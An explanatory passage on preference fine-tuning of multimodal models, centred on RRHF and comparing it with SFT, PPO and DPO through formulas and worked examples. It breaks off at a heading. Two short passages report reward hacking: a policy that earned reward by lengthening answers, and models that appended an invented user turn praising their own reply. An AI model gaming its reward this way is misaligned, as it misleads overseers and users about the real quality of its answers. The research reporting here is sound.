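# Fine-tuning multimodal models on ranked answers: RRHF and its extensions

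## How are multimodal models usually trained on human preferences?

RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) fine-tunes a language model on several answers to each prompt, ranked from best to worst, so that the model assigns higher probability to the better answers. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for text as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Two extensions from 2025, MRRHF and RRHF-V, apply it to vision-language models, which process images as well as text.

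Wang, Huo and colleagues describe the common pipeline for multimodal models (models that handle more than one kind of data) in *MSRL* (2026). The stages are pretraining on large collections of images and text, supervised fine-tuning on curated tasks, and preference alignment, in which the model learns which of its possible answers people prefer. Fine-tuning on ranked answers belongs to this last stage. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) that most leading multimodal models in early 2025 still stopped after supervised fine-tuning. By November 2025, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* from Alibaba's Qwen team listed supervised fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning as its standard sequence.

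### From a picture to the probability of an answer

A vision-language model usually has three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the text. LLaVA, the early open model of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix as its projector. Qwen3-VL uses a small two-layer network that also compresses each 2×2 block of image vectors into one. The language model then treats image and text alike. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the related Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the model's context like the embedding of any other token.

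A token is a word or a piece of a word. The language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the answer so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Since a product of several hundred fractions is vanishingly small, researchers add logarithms instead:

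$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the image plus the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $\pi$ is the model, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls the policy. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and each extra token can only lower that sum, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Some methods, including RRHF, therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens.

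### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect inputs with good answers and adjust the model's weights to raise the log-probability of those answers. People or another model can write the answers. About 40 contractors wrote them for OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). For LLaVA, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote roughly 150,000 dialogues about images. GPT-4 had only captions and object positions, not the images, so some of the training answers were wrong about the image.

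SFT teaches a model to follow instructions in a sensible format, but its loss contains only good answers, so it doesn't single out particular bad answers and make them less probable. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao et al., 2023) attributes much of the false content in image descriptions to this gap, because the model never learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable descriptions. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2023) identifies another cause. The person who writes a training answer does not know what the model can make out in the picture, and if the answer mentions a detail too fine for the image encoder, the model learns to guess.

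Another limit is that somebody has to write the good answer, which people often find harder than saying which of two answers is better.

### Reward models and PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from such comparisons. In the InstructGPT version, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The developers then took a copy of the fine-tuned model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$, and trained this reward model to give higher numbers to the answers that people preferred.

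The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired contests. It sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all comparisons, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The target is noisy: Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

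Once the reward model exists, training looks for a policy that earns high rewards without moving far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

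The classic algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and it keeps four models in memory:

- The policy, which writes answers and whose weights change.
- The reward model, which scores each finished answer.
- The reference model, which supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
- The value model, which estimates how much reward to expect from an answer while it is still incomplete.

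In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and PPO compares the reward, minus the penalty, with the value model's estimate. Tokens that led to more reward than expected become more probable, and the others become less probable. A clipping rule keeps each step small. In Yuan and colleagues' PPO baseline, there was no further gain from changing a token's probability once it had moved 20% from its value at sampling time. Memory use grows quickly when images are involved. Sun and colleagues trained a policy of 7 billion parameters against a reward model of 13 billion, which made the value model 13 billion as well. To fit everything on one GPU, they had to train small added matrices (a technique called LoRA) instead of the full weights. GRPO, a more recent algorithm, does not use a value model.

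### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the KL-limited objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

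$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

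Each fraction is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since training began. The difference between the two logarithms measures how much more the preferred answer's probability has grown, proportionally, than the rejected one's. Multiplying this difference by $\beta$ gives a reward gap, which $\sigma$ converts into a predicted probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, both fractions equal 1, the predicted probability is 50% for every comparison, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

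During training, the loss pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, most strongly on comparisons the model currently gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. The loss only requires the preferred answer to gain probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The preferred answer can therefore remain less probable than the rejected one, and both can become less probable as long as the rejected answer falls further.

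With DPO, developers sample the answers and collect the judgements once, before training, so it takes much less compute than PPO. The drawback, as *WMVLM* (2026) notes, is that the policy no longer explores by generating new answers during training.

### What images add

Vision-language models can hallucinate, meaning they write fluent, plausible answers that contradict the picture. This comes partly from the language model's knowledge of which things usually appear together. Yu, Yao and colleagues measured this effect in LLaVA 1.5, a 2023 model. Its hallucination rate for the ten objects most common in living rooms was 25.2% across the test set and 41.8% on pictures of living rooms. In their human evaluation, even GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, made obvious false statements in 45.9% of its answers, though many of the questions came from a benchmark designed to cause such errors.

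Answers about images are also harder to compare. A judge has to check a long description against the picture detail by detail, and *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) points out that the false content is often a small part of an otherwise faithful answer. If one description misstates the time on a clock and another invents a chair, annotators may well disagree about which is better, and neither choice gives the model the correct time.

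Human-annotated multimodal preferences are also scarce. Wang and colleagues, who call the scarcity "profound", used about a million labelled comparisons of text to train a reward model for images. For the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance had people rate several candidate answers on a five-point scale, and an earlier reward model suggested an order to speed up the work. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) describes the faults of cheaper substitutes for human ratings. Judgements from other AI models are biased by position and style. Rules that check the final answer miss bad reasoning behind it. Inserting errors into good answers may teach a reward model to recognise the editing rather than the falsehood.

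The choice of errors in the training data matters even when a reward model trains without human preference labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model that learned only to score web captions above altered versions of the same captions. Labelled data was used only to choose which layer of the underlying vision-language model the reward model reads. Two copies trained on separate halves of the alterations tied on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

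### Two early attempts

Sun and colleagues describe their LLaVA-RLHF as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. They paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons, telling annotators to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and then ran PPO. Plain RLHF led to reward hacking, in which the policy earned higher rewards by giving longer answers rather than more truthful ones. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions on which GPT-4 grades answers for hallucination, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 both before and after plain RLHF. Sun and colleagues then gave the reward model extra facts, such as human-written captions of the image, and penalised wrong multiple-choice answers and length, after which the score rose to 2.1.

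The paper's abstract claims a 60% improvement on this benchmark over other baselines. That roughly matches the increase from the original LLaVA's score of 1.3 to 2.1, but better SFT data accounted for 0.5 of those 0.8 points before any reinforcement learning.

RLHF-V, from Yu, Yao and colleagues, used corrections instead of rankings. Annotators rewrote the false segments in 1,400 answers, so that the preferred and rejected versions differed only where the model had been wrong. Answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Training used a variant of DPO that gave the corrected tokens five times the weight of the others, and it took less than an hour on eight GPUs. The share of answers with an error about objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, which is the often-quoted 34.8% relative reduction in hallucinations. Counting every kind of error, the share fell from 74.7% to 55.5%.

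Ordinary fine-tuning on VQAv2, a collection of human-labelled questions about images, brought the overall share down to 65.1% without the preference data. This was half of the total drop, but the fine-tuning did not reduce object errors. Standard DPO on the same corrections reached 57.5%, a difference of about three answers from the weighted variant on a test of 146 questions. So learning from corrections seems reasonably well supported, at least for objects, but there is little evidence that the special weighting helps.

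### Two meanings of "paired"

Researchers use the word "pair" for two different things. An input-output pair is an input with its correct output, such as a photograph and an accurate caption. SFT needs these. A preference pair is a preferred answer and a rejected answer to the same input, and DPO and reward models learn from these. (A third, looser usage also turns up: *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as pairing each input with a reward.)

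Ouyang and colleagues used a different kind of data for each stage of InstructGPT's training: about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for SFT, 33,000 prompts with rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for PPO. In RLHF-V, by contrast, a corrected answer serves both as a demonstration, since it is close to a correct output, and as the preferred answer in a preference pair.

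"Unpaired data" here means inputs that come without a correct output. A photograph taken in the rain is a typical example, because nobody has a picture of the same scene at the same moment in clear weather. SFT therefore has no target to copy. But a person, or a model that scores image quality, can still compare two attempts to remove the rain, and that comparison yields a preference pair.

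## How does RRHF turn a ranking of answers into a training signal?

Yuan and colleagues build RRHF's loss from two parts. The first penalizes the model for each pair of answers in which it gives the lower-ranked answer a higher probability. The second is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the best answer.

### The rank loss

Developers first collect $k$ answers to each prompt. The answers can come from the model itself, a stronger model or people, and bad answers are useful too. The main experiments used $k = 6$, with four answers from the starting model and two from the dataset.

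A reward model or a human judge then gives each answer $y_i$ a reward $r_i$. This scoring happens before training, so the reward model doesn't have to share memory with the model being trained. RRHF still needs a reward model, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, unless people rank the answers.

During training, the model computes a length-normalised log-probability for each answer:

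$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so $p_i$ is the average log-probability per token. A $p$ of −0.7 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-0.7}$, or about 50%. Dividing by length can change which answer scores higher. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total log-probability of −6.9, while an answer of forty tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a total of −20.4. Averaging puts the longer answer ahead, at −0.51 against −0.69.

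The rank loss compares every pair of answers with different rewards:

$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

In each pair, $y_i$ is the worse answer and $y_j$ the better one. The pair's loss is the worse answer's $p$ minus the better one's, or zero if that difference is negative. Six answers with six different rewards make 15 pairs.

Yuan and colleagues took this loss from *BRIO* (2022), a method for training summarisation models. According to *BRIDO* (2025), a later variant, BRIO ranked candidate summaries by ROUGE, a measure of their overlap with a reference summary. BRIO therefore needed a reference summary for every document. RRHF replaces ROUGE with a reward, which doesn't require one.

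### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The model gives them $p$ values of −0.9, −1.1 and −0.7. C has the lowest reward but is the most probable under the model.

| Better answer | Worse answer | $p$ of the better | $p$ of the worse | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0 |
| A | C | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | C | −1.1 | −0.7 | 0.4 |

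The rank loss is $2p_C - p_A - p_B = 0.6$, so a training step gives twice as much weight to lowering $p_C$ as to raising either $p_A$ or $p_B$.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) derive the general rule in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*. Each pair in the wrong order pushes the better answer up and the worse one down with a weight of 1, and a pair in the right order adds nothing. The gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and C, yet both pairs push equally hard. The sizes of the rewards make no difference either, so with rewards of 0.8, 0.79 and 0.1, the loss would still be 0.6.

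Suppose that a few steps later the values for A, B and C are −0.85, −1.05 and −0.95. A is now ahead of C, so the only remaining rank loss is the 0.1 between B and C, and it no longer affects A. Once C drops below B, the rank loss and its gradient are both zero until some pair falls out of order again.

This cut-off limits how far the loss can lower the probability of a bad answer. Wang, Li and colleagues consider the limit too weak because the loss lowers that probability at full strength whenever a pair is out of order. They found that RRHF reduced accuracy on school maths problems.

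### Why there are no margins

BRIO asks for more than the right order. As *BRIDO* sets out, its loss can include a margin, a minimum gap between two answers, which grows with the number of places between them in the ranking:

$$\max\big(0,\; p_i - p_j + \lambda_{ij}\big), \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \lambda \times (\text{places between } i \text{ and } j)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, A must lead B by 0.1 and C by 0.2, and B must lead C by 0.1. In the original example, A already leads B by 0.2, so that pair still adds nothing to the loss. The other two pairs now add 0.4 and 0.5, raising the total from 0.6 to 0.9. Training would also continue after the order was right, until all the gaps were wide enough.

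Yuan and colleagues left out the margins because RRHF gave good results without them and finding a suitable $\lambda$ takes time. They did not report a comparison of the two versions. Without margins, the rank loss is zero whether better answers lead by a little or a lot. It would also be zero if the model gave A, B and C the same $p$.

### Cross-entropy on the best answer

The rank loss also says nothing about how probable the answers should be overall. As with DPO, all the answers could become less probable while their order improved. The second part of RRHF's loss pulls the other way, by raising the probability of the answer with the highest reward:

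$$L_{\mathrm{ft}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{best},t} \mid x, y_{\mathrm{best},<t}), \qquad L = L_{\mathrm{rank}} + L_{\mathrm{ft}}$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With only one human-written answer per prompt, there would be no pairs to rank, and RRHF would reduce to SFT.

The cross-entropy is a sum over tokens, while $p$ is an average. If A has 100 tokens, its cross-entropy is 90, compared with a rank loss of 0.6. In the gradient, the cross-entropy pushes each of A's tokens up with a weight of 1, while a pair in the wrong order does so with a weight of 1/100. Code for SFT often averages the loss over tokens instead, which would make the cross-entropy in the example 0.9 and give both pushes on A the same weight.

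Anyone who reimplements RRHF has to choose whether to sum or average the cross-entropy over the answer's tokens, which changes its balance with the rank loss by a factor equal to the answer's length. The choice also affects how to interpret a preliminary finding by Yuan and colleagues, who followed BRIO in trying to multiply the rank loss by 10 and by 100 and got worse results. For a 100-token answer, a factor of 100 would roughly balance the two losses if the cross-entropy is a sum, but would make the rank loss far outweigh the cross-entropy if it is an average. Liu and colleagues keep the sum in their version of the formula and give it an adjustable weight.

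### The 2023 experiments

The original RRHF experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Yuan and colleagues took their prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which each dialogue has one preferred and one rejected reply. They started from three text-only models with 7 billion parameters: LLaMA, Alpaca (LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions), and Alpaca further fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred replies.

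One proxy reward model, a stand-in for human judgement trained on the same data, scored the candidate answers for training and graded the finished models. PPO and RRHF can therefore be compared fairly, since both optimize the same score. But a higher score only shows that a method is good at raising that score, and people may disagree with the proxy.

Collecting the answers took four to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took about as long. Yuan and colleagues used the same training settings as for SFT. The loss levelled off and the average reward peaked in the third and last pass through the data.

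The table shows average rewards on test prompts, where values closer to zero are better. For RRHF, the starting model generated its four answers using diverse beam search, which tracks several highly probable answers at once and penalises similarity between them.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
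| Alpaca fine-tuned on preferred answers | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

Yuan and colleagues write that RRHF consistently beats PPO, but the two tied when training started from Alpaca, the strongest starting point. RRHF's score in that comparison is the average of three runs, which scored −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05. RRHF reached −0.96 when Alpaca's answers came from top-p sampling, which here means drawing each token at random according to its probability. The difference between that score and the average is larger than the spread of the three runs, though the paper gives only one figure for top-p sampling.

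RRHF's large reward lead when starting from LLaMA also calls for some caution, because perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 21 to 67, compared with 43 under PPO. With plain beam search, RRHF did better on both measures, with a reward of −1.27 and a perplexity of 17.

PPO might perform better than this baseline suggests. The baseline used a public code library's settings for a different model with 6 billion parameters. RRHF also trained on the dataset's two answers to each prompt, which PPO did not.

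Human judges found little difference between RRHF and PPO. Over 100 pairs of answers from the Alpaca models, RRHF won 27, tied 48 and lost 25. That lead of two is well within chance, though Yuan and colleagues take it as a win for RRHF. Judges chose the same label for only 57.7% of the pairs they had in common. RRHF had a clear lead against the preferred answers in the dataset, with 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses.

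In a smaller test, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. RRHF scored 0.861, compared with 0.796 for PPO without a KL penalty. RRHF scored only 0.799 when it trained without the original continuations from the dataset, so most of its advantage in this test came from that extra data.

### Scoring answers with the trained model

Because RRHF trains $p$ to rank answers in the same order as the rewards, the trained model can also act as a reward model. Yuan and colleagues checked how often the model gave the preferred answer in the dataset a higher $p$ than the rejected one, a test where random guessing would score 50%.

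| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward model | 68.49% |
| Alpaca after RRHF | 61.75% |
| Alpaca after PPO | 46.03% |
| Alpaca | 45.13% |
| LLaMA | 45.09% |

RRHF learned its ranking from the proxy, so it was unlikely to beat the proxy on this test. The comparison with PPO is more informative. The Alpaca models trained with RRHF and PPO wrote answers that got similar scores from the proxy, but only the RRHF model could tell good answers from bad ones with any reliability. A model can evidently learn to write better answers without learning to rank other people's answers correctly, and the rank loss teaches ranking directly.

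### Which ingredients matter

The rank loss also seems to help the model write better answers. Yuan and colleagues removed it and trained Alpaca with only the cross-entropy loss, on the best of six answers to each prompt. The average reward was −1.14, compared with −1.03 for the full method with the same answers. Alpaca started from −1.18, so the rank loss accounts for 0.11 of the 0.15 gain. This is a single ablation on one model, but the effect is larger than the differences between repeated runs.

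*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports a similar result for fine-tuning on the best of several samples. The approach is valid in theory, but it uses data inefficiently and brought only marginal improvement in practice, plausibly because it discards the other answers and, with them, information about why the best one was better.

The quality of the candidate answers matters at least as much. When RRHF trained only on the two answers in the dataset, all three starting models ended at −1.31, even though they had begun far apart. This was a large improvement for LLaMA, but Alpaca fell from −1.18 because the dataset's answers were worse than the ones it could already write. Alpaca improved to −1.08 when it trained only on its own four answers, and to −1.03 when it trained on both sets.

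In that last comparison, adding the dataset's answers helped even though they scored −1.50 on average, well below Alpaca's own. Some of them were the best answer available for their prompt, and the rest added more pairs to the rank loss.

### Does RRHF learn best-of-n sampling?

Best-of-n sampling improves answers without training. The model generates $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This works well but takes $n$ times as much computation per reply. With four answers per prompt, it raised Alpaca's average reward to −0.97, close to what RRHF achieved with one.

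Yuan and colleagues argue that RRHF learns to imitate choosing the best of $n$ answers, and that the trained model's single answer is about as good as the best of the candidates it trained on. RRHF collects the $n$ answers once, before training, instead of generating them every time somebody uses the model.

Yuan and colleagues' formula for this claim is slightly off. It places the maximum outside the average, which would mean that the trained model matches the best single source of answers. The paper's text makes clear that they mean the average reward of the best answer to each prompt, which can be higher. For example, if one source earns rewards of 0 and 1 on two prompts and another earns 1 and 0, each source averages 0.5, but the best answers average 1.

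The RRHF paper supports the claim with comparisons like the following one of models trained from Alpaca with diverse beam search. In rounds 2 and 3, the previous round's model generated new answers.

| Candidate answers | Average of all candidates | Average of the best candidate | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's answers only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca's own answers only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
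| Both, round 1 | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Both, round 2 | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Both, round 3 | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

The claim is fairly accurate for a single round of training. In all ten such settings that Yuan and colleagues list, across the three starting models, the trained model scores within 0.08 of the best candidate. In later rounds it falls 0.19 and then 0.29 below the best candidate. The trained model covers 80% of the distance from the average candidate to the best one in round 1, 47% in round 2 and 28% in round 3.

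Part of that widening gap could come from how the rewards were computed. Some models had learned to continue the dialogue by writing a user turn that praised their own reply, which inflated their rewards. Yuan and colleagues cut test answers off after the first turn to remove such text, but did not cut the training answers. If the candidates in later rounds contained invented praise, their best rewards are too high. They also report that rewards for uncut test answers stay close to those of the best candidates, but that match depends on counting the invented praise as quality.

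Matching average rewards are also weaker evidence than the phrase "best-of-n learner" suggests, because two models can have the same average reward and write quite different answers. *BOND* (2024) derives a formula for the probability that best-of-n sampling returns a given answer and trains the model to match that distribution, while RRHF's loss contains no such target. One round of RRHF probably gets most of the benefit of best-of-n sampling, as measured by the reward model that ranked the answers.

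### The ceiling, and how to raise it

If that reading is right, the candidate answers limit how good the trained model can become. The rank loss can only compare answers that some source has produced. If all six candidates make the same mistake, the ranking cannot discourage it, and the cross-entropy loss even trains the model to repeat it. A model may still generalise from many rankings to answers better than any it has seen, so the limit is empirical rather than mathematical. But there is hardly any sign of this in Yuan and colleagues' results, where a trained model beat its best candidates in only one setting, by 0.01.

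Collecting more answers per prompt brings diminishing returns, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes for best-of-n sampling in general. If the answers are independent draws from one model, the best of $n$ is, on average, better than a share $n/(n+1)$ of what the model would write. That share is 80% for four answers, 89% for eight and 94% for sixteen, so each doubling of the number of answers adds about half as much as the one before.

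Another option is to repeat the whole procedure. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that one round of training a model to imitate best-of-n sampling makes it only as good as best-of-n sampling from the starting model, and that further rounds start from the improved model. For RRHF, the returns diminished here too. The first round from Alpaca added 0.16 to the average reward, the second 0.06 and the third 0.02. Human judges still preferred the second-round model to the first-round model in 10 of 100 comparisons and rated the other 90 as ties. Sampling continuously during training can raise the reward much more, but it brings back the instability that RRHF was meant to avoid.

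Finally, stronger models can supply the answers. Yuan and colleagues tried this with Wombat, a chat model they trained from Alpaca on about 46,000 prompts. Each prompt had five candidate answers: two from ChatGPT, one from an InstructGPT model, one from LLaMA and one from Alpaca. ChatGPT also ranked the answers by scoring each from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety. The sum of the four scores served as the reward.

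On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 616 points in total and Alpaca scored 567. A fairer comparison is with a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts, because it learned from the same strong model without ranking. Wombat scored 612 to that version's 574, a lead of about half a point per question. This suggests that ranking improves on imitation alone, but Wombat was also trained on more answers per prompt, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

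Wombat lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669, which Yuan and colleagues attribute mainly to weaker logical reasoning. Two of the five candidates for every prompt had come from ChatGPT, so a model that matched its best candidates should have come close. The best-of-n reading therefore seems to hold mostly when the candidates are no better than what the model can already produce. When the answers come from a much stronger model, the student's own abilities limit it more than the quality of the candidates does.

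## How does ranking differ from RLHF and DPO?

RRHF, PPO and DPO can all learn from the judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another. The table compares how they do it. It also includes GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that, like RRHF, compares several answers to the same prompt.

| | PPO | GRPO | DPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in memory | Four: policy, reference, reward, value | Up to three: policy, reference, reward | Two: policy, reference | One, or two with a reward model |
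| Source of answers | The policy, during training | The policy, during training | Any source, before training | Any source, usually before training |
| Answers per prompt | One is enough | A group, such as 8 or 64 | Two | Two or more |
| Size or order of rewards | Size | Size relative to the group | Order | Order |
| Limit on drift from the starting model | KL penalty and clipping | Clipping, often with a KL penalty | Reference model inside the loss | No explicit limit |
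| Reward model | Needed, unless a rule can score answers | Needed, unless a rule can score answers | Not needed | Needed, unless people rank the answers |

Some of these entries depend on the implementation. In DPO, neither the reference model nor the answers change during training, so developers can compute the reference probabilities once and then keep only the policy in memory. DPO can also use longer rankings by splitting them into pairs. In a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt and made six pairs from them.

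RRHF needs fewer models than PPO. It needs no value model because the other answers to a prompt show whether a reward is high or low for that prompt. Yuan and colleagues added only 30 lines to their supervised fine-tuning code to implement it. However, all the answers to a prompt go through the model in the same training step, and they processed one prompt at a time on each 80 GB GPU, with texts cut to 192 tokens.

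RRHF also has no KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because the answers come from a fixed model before training. Under PPO, the policy keeps changing and may start to write answers that the reward model scores very inaccurately. RRHF avoids this risk, but its loss doesn't measure how far the model has moved from its starting point. One LLaMA model's perplexity tripled under RRHF, which suggests that the drift can be considerable.

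### DPO and RRHF on the same two answers

Suppose answers A and C from the earlier example each have 20 tokens. A has the higher reward, but its total log-probability is −18 and C's is −14, so C is about 55 times as probable. The reference model is a copy of the starting model, so it gives the same values.

For this pair, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(A) - \log \pi(C) + c]\big), \qquad c = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A) = 4$$

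The constant $c$ is the reference model's log-probability for the worse answer minus its log-probability for the better one. At the start, the policy's difference is −4, which cancels $c$ and leaves a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. If A had started at −14 and C at −18, $c$ would be −4 and the policy's difference would be 4, so the loss would still be 0.693. DPO therefore begins with the same loss and the same gradient weight whether the initial order is right or wrong.

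Now suppose training brings both answers to −16, so they are equally probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.4)$, or 0.513. So the DPO loss falls by about a quarter before A overtakes C.

RRHF's rank loss for the pair, by contrast, starts at 0.2 and reaches zero when the answers draw level.

With these numbers, the two losses initially have gradients of equal size with respect to each answer's total log-probability: $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ for DPO and $1/20 = 0.05$ for the rank loss, which averages over 20 tokens. The rank loss's gradient stays at that size until the order is right, then drops to zero. DPO's gradient has fallen only to 0.04 when the answers are equally probable, and it doesn't fall to half its initial size until A is about 1,100 times as probable as C.

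RRHF's cross-entropy term keeps raising the probability of A after the rank loss reaches zero. This can widen the gap between A and C, but it does not directly lower the probability of C.

### How often DPO corrects the order

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove the general version of this calculation in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. A pair is in the right order exactly when its DPO loss is at or below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. The larger the reference model's error, the lower the loss must be.

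Long answers can make this much harder. If A and C had 100 tokens each but kept their averages, $c$ would be 20 and the threshold would drop from 0.513 to 0.127. DPO's push would lose about three quarters of its initial strength by the time the two answers became equally likely. RRHF's rank loss would still start at 0.2 and push steadily until the order was right, though it would spread that push over 100 tokens.

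Chen and colleagues trained three text models with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and followed a sample of 1,000 training pairs. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs when the loss on held-out data was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap in pairs already in the right order.

In tests of public models trained with DPO or RLHF, most ranked fewer than 60% of answer pairs correctly on common datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Zephyr-7B-DPO, for instance, ranked 42% correctly by total log-probability and 54% by average log-probability per token. Preferred answers are often longer, which lowers their totals and helps explain the 42%.

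Some wrong orders are what the DPO objective asks for, however. Chen and colleagues show that a perfectly trained policy $\pi^*$ would satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(C)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of people who prefer A. In the example, with $\beta = 0.1$, A would end up ahead only if more than about 60% of people preferred it. At 55%, C would remain about seven times as probable. This is the KL penalty at work, since a weak preference isn't enough to overturn a strong tendency of the reference model.

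This doesn't explain most of the errors in the public models. For Zephyr, the formula gives a typical ideal accuracy of 98% or 99%, depending on the measure, far above what the model achieved. The formula also assumes that developers know $\alpha$. Most datasets record only one judgment per pair, which amounts to treating $\alpha$ as 1. The DPO loss can then keep falling as long as A becomes more likely relative to C, so $\beta$ slows the drift but doesn't set an endpoint.

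### Does the order matter?

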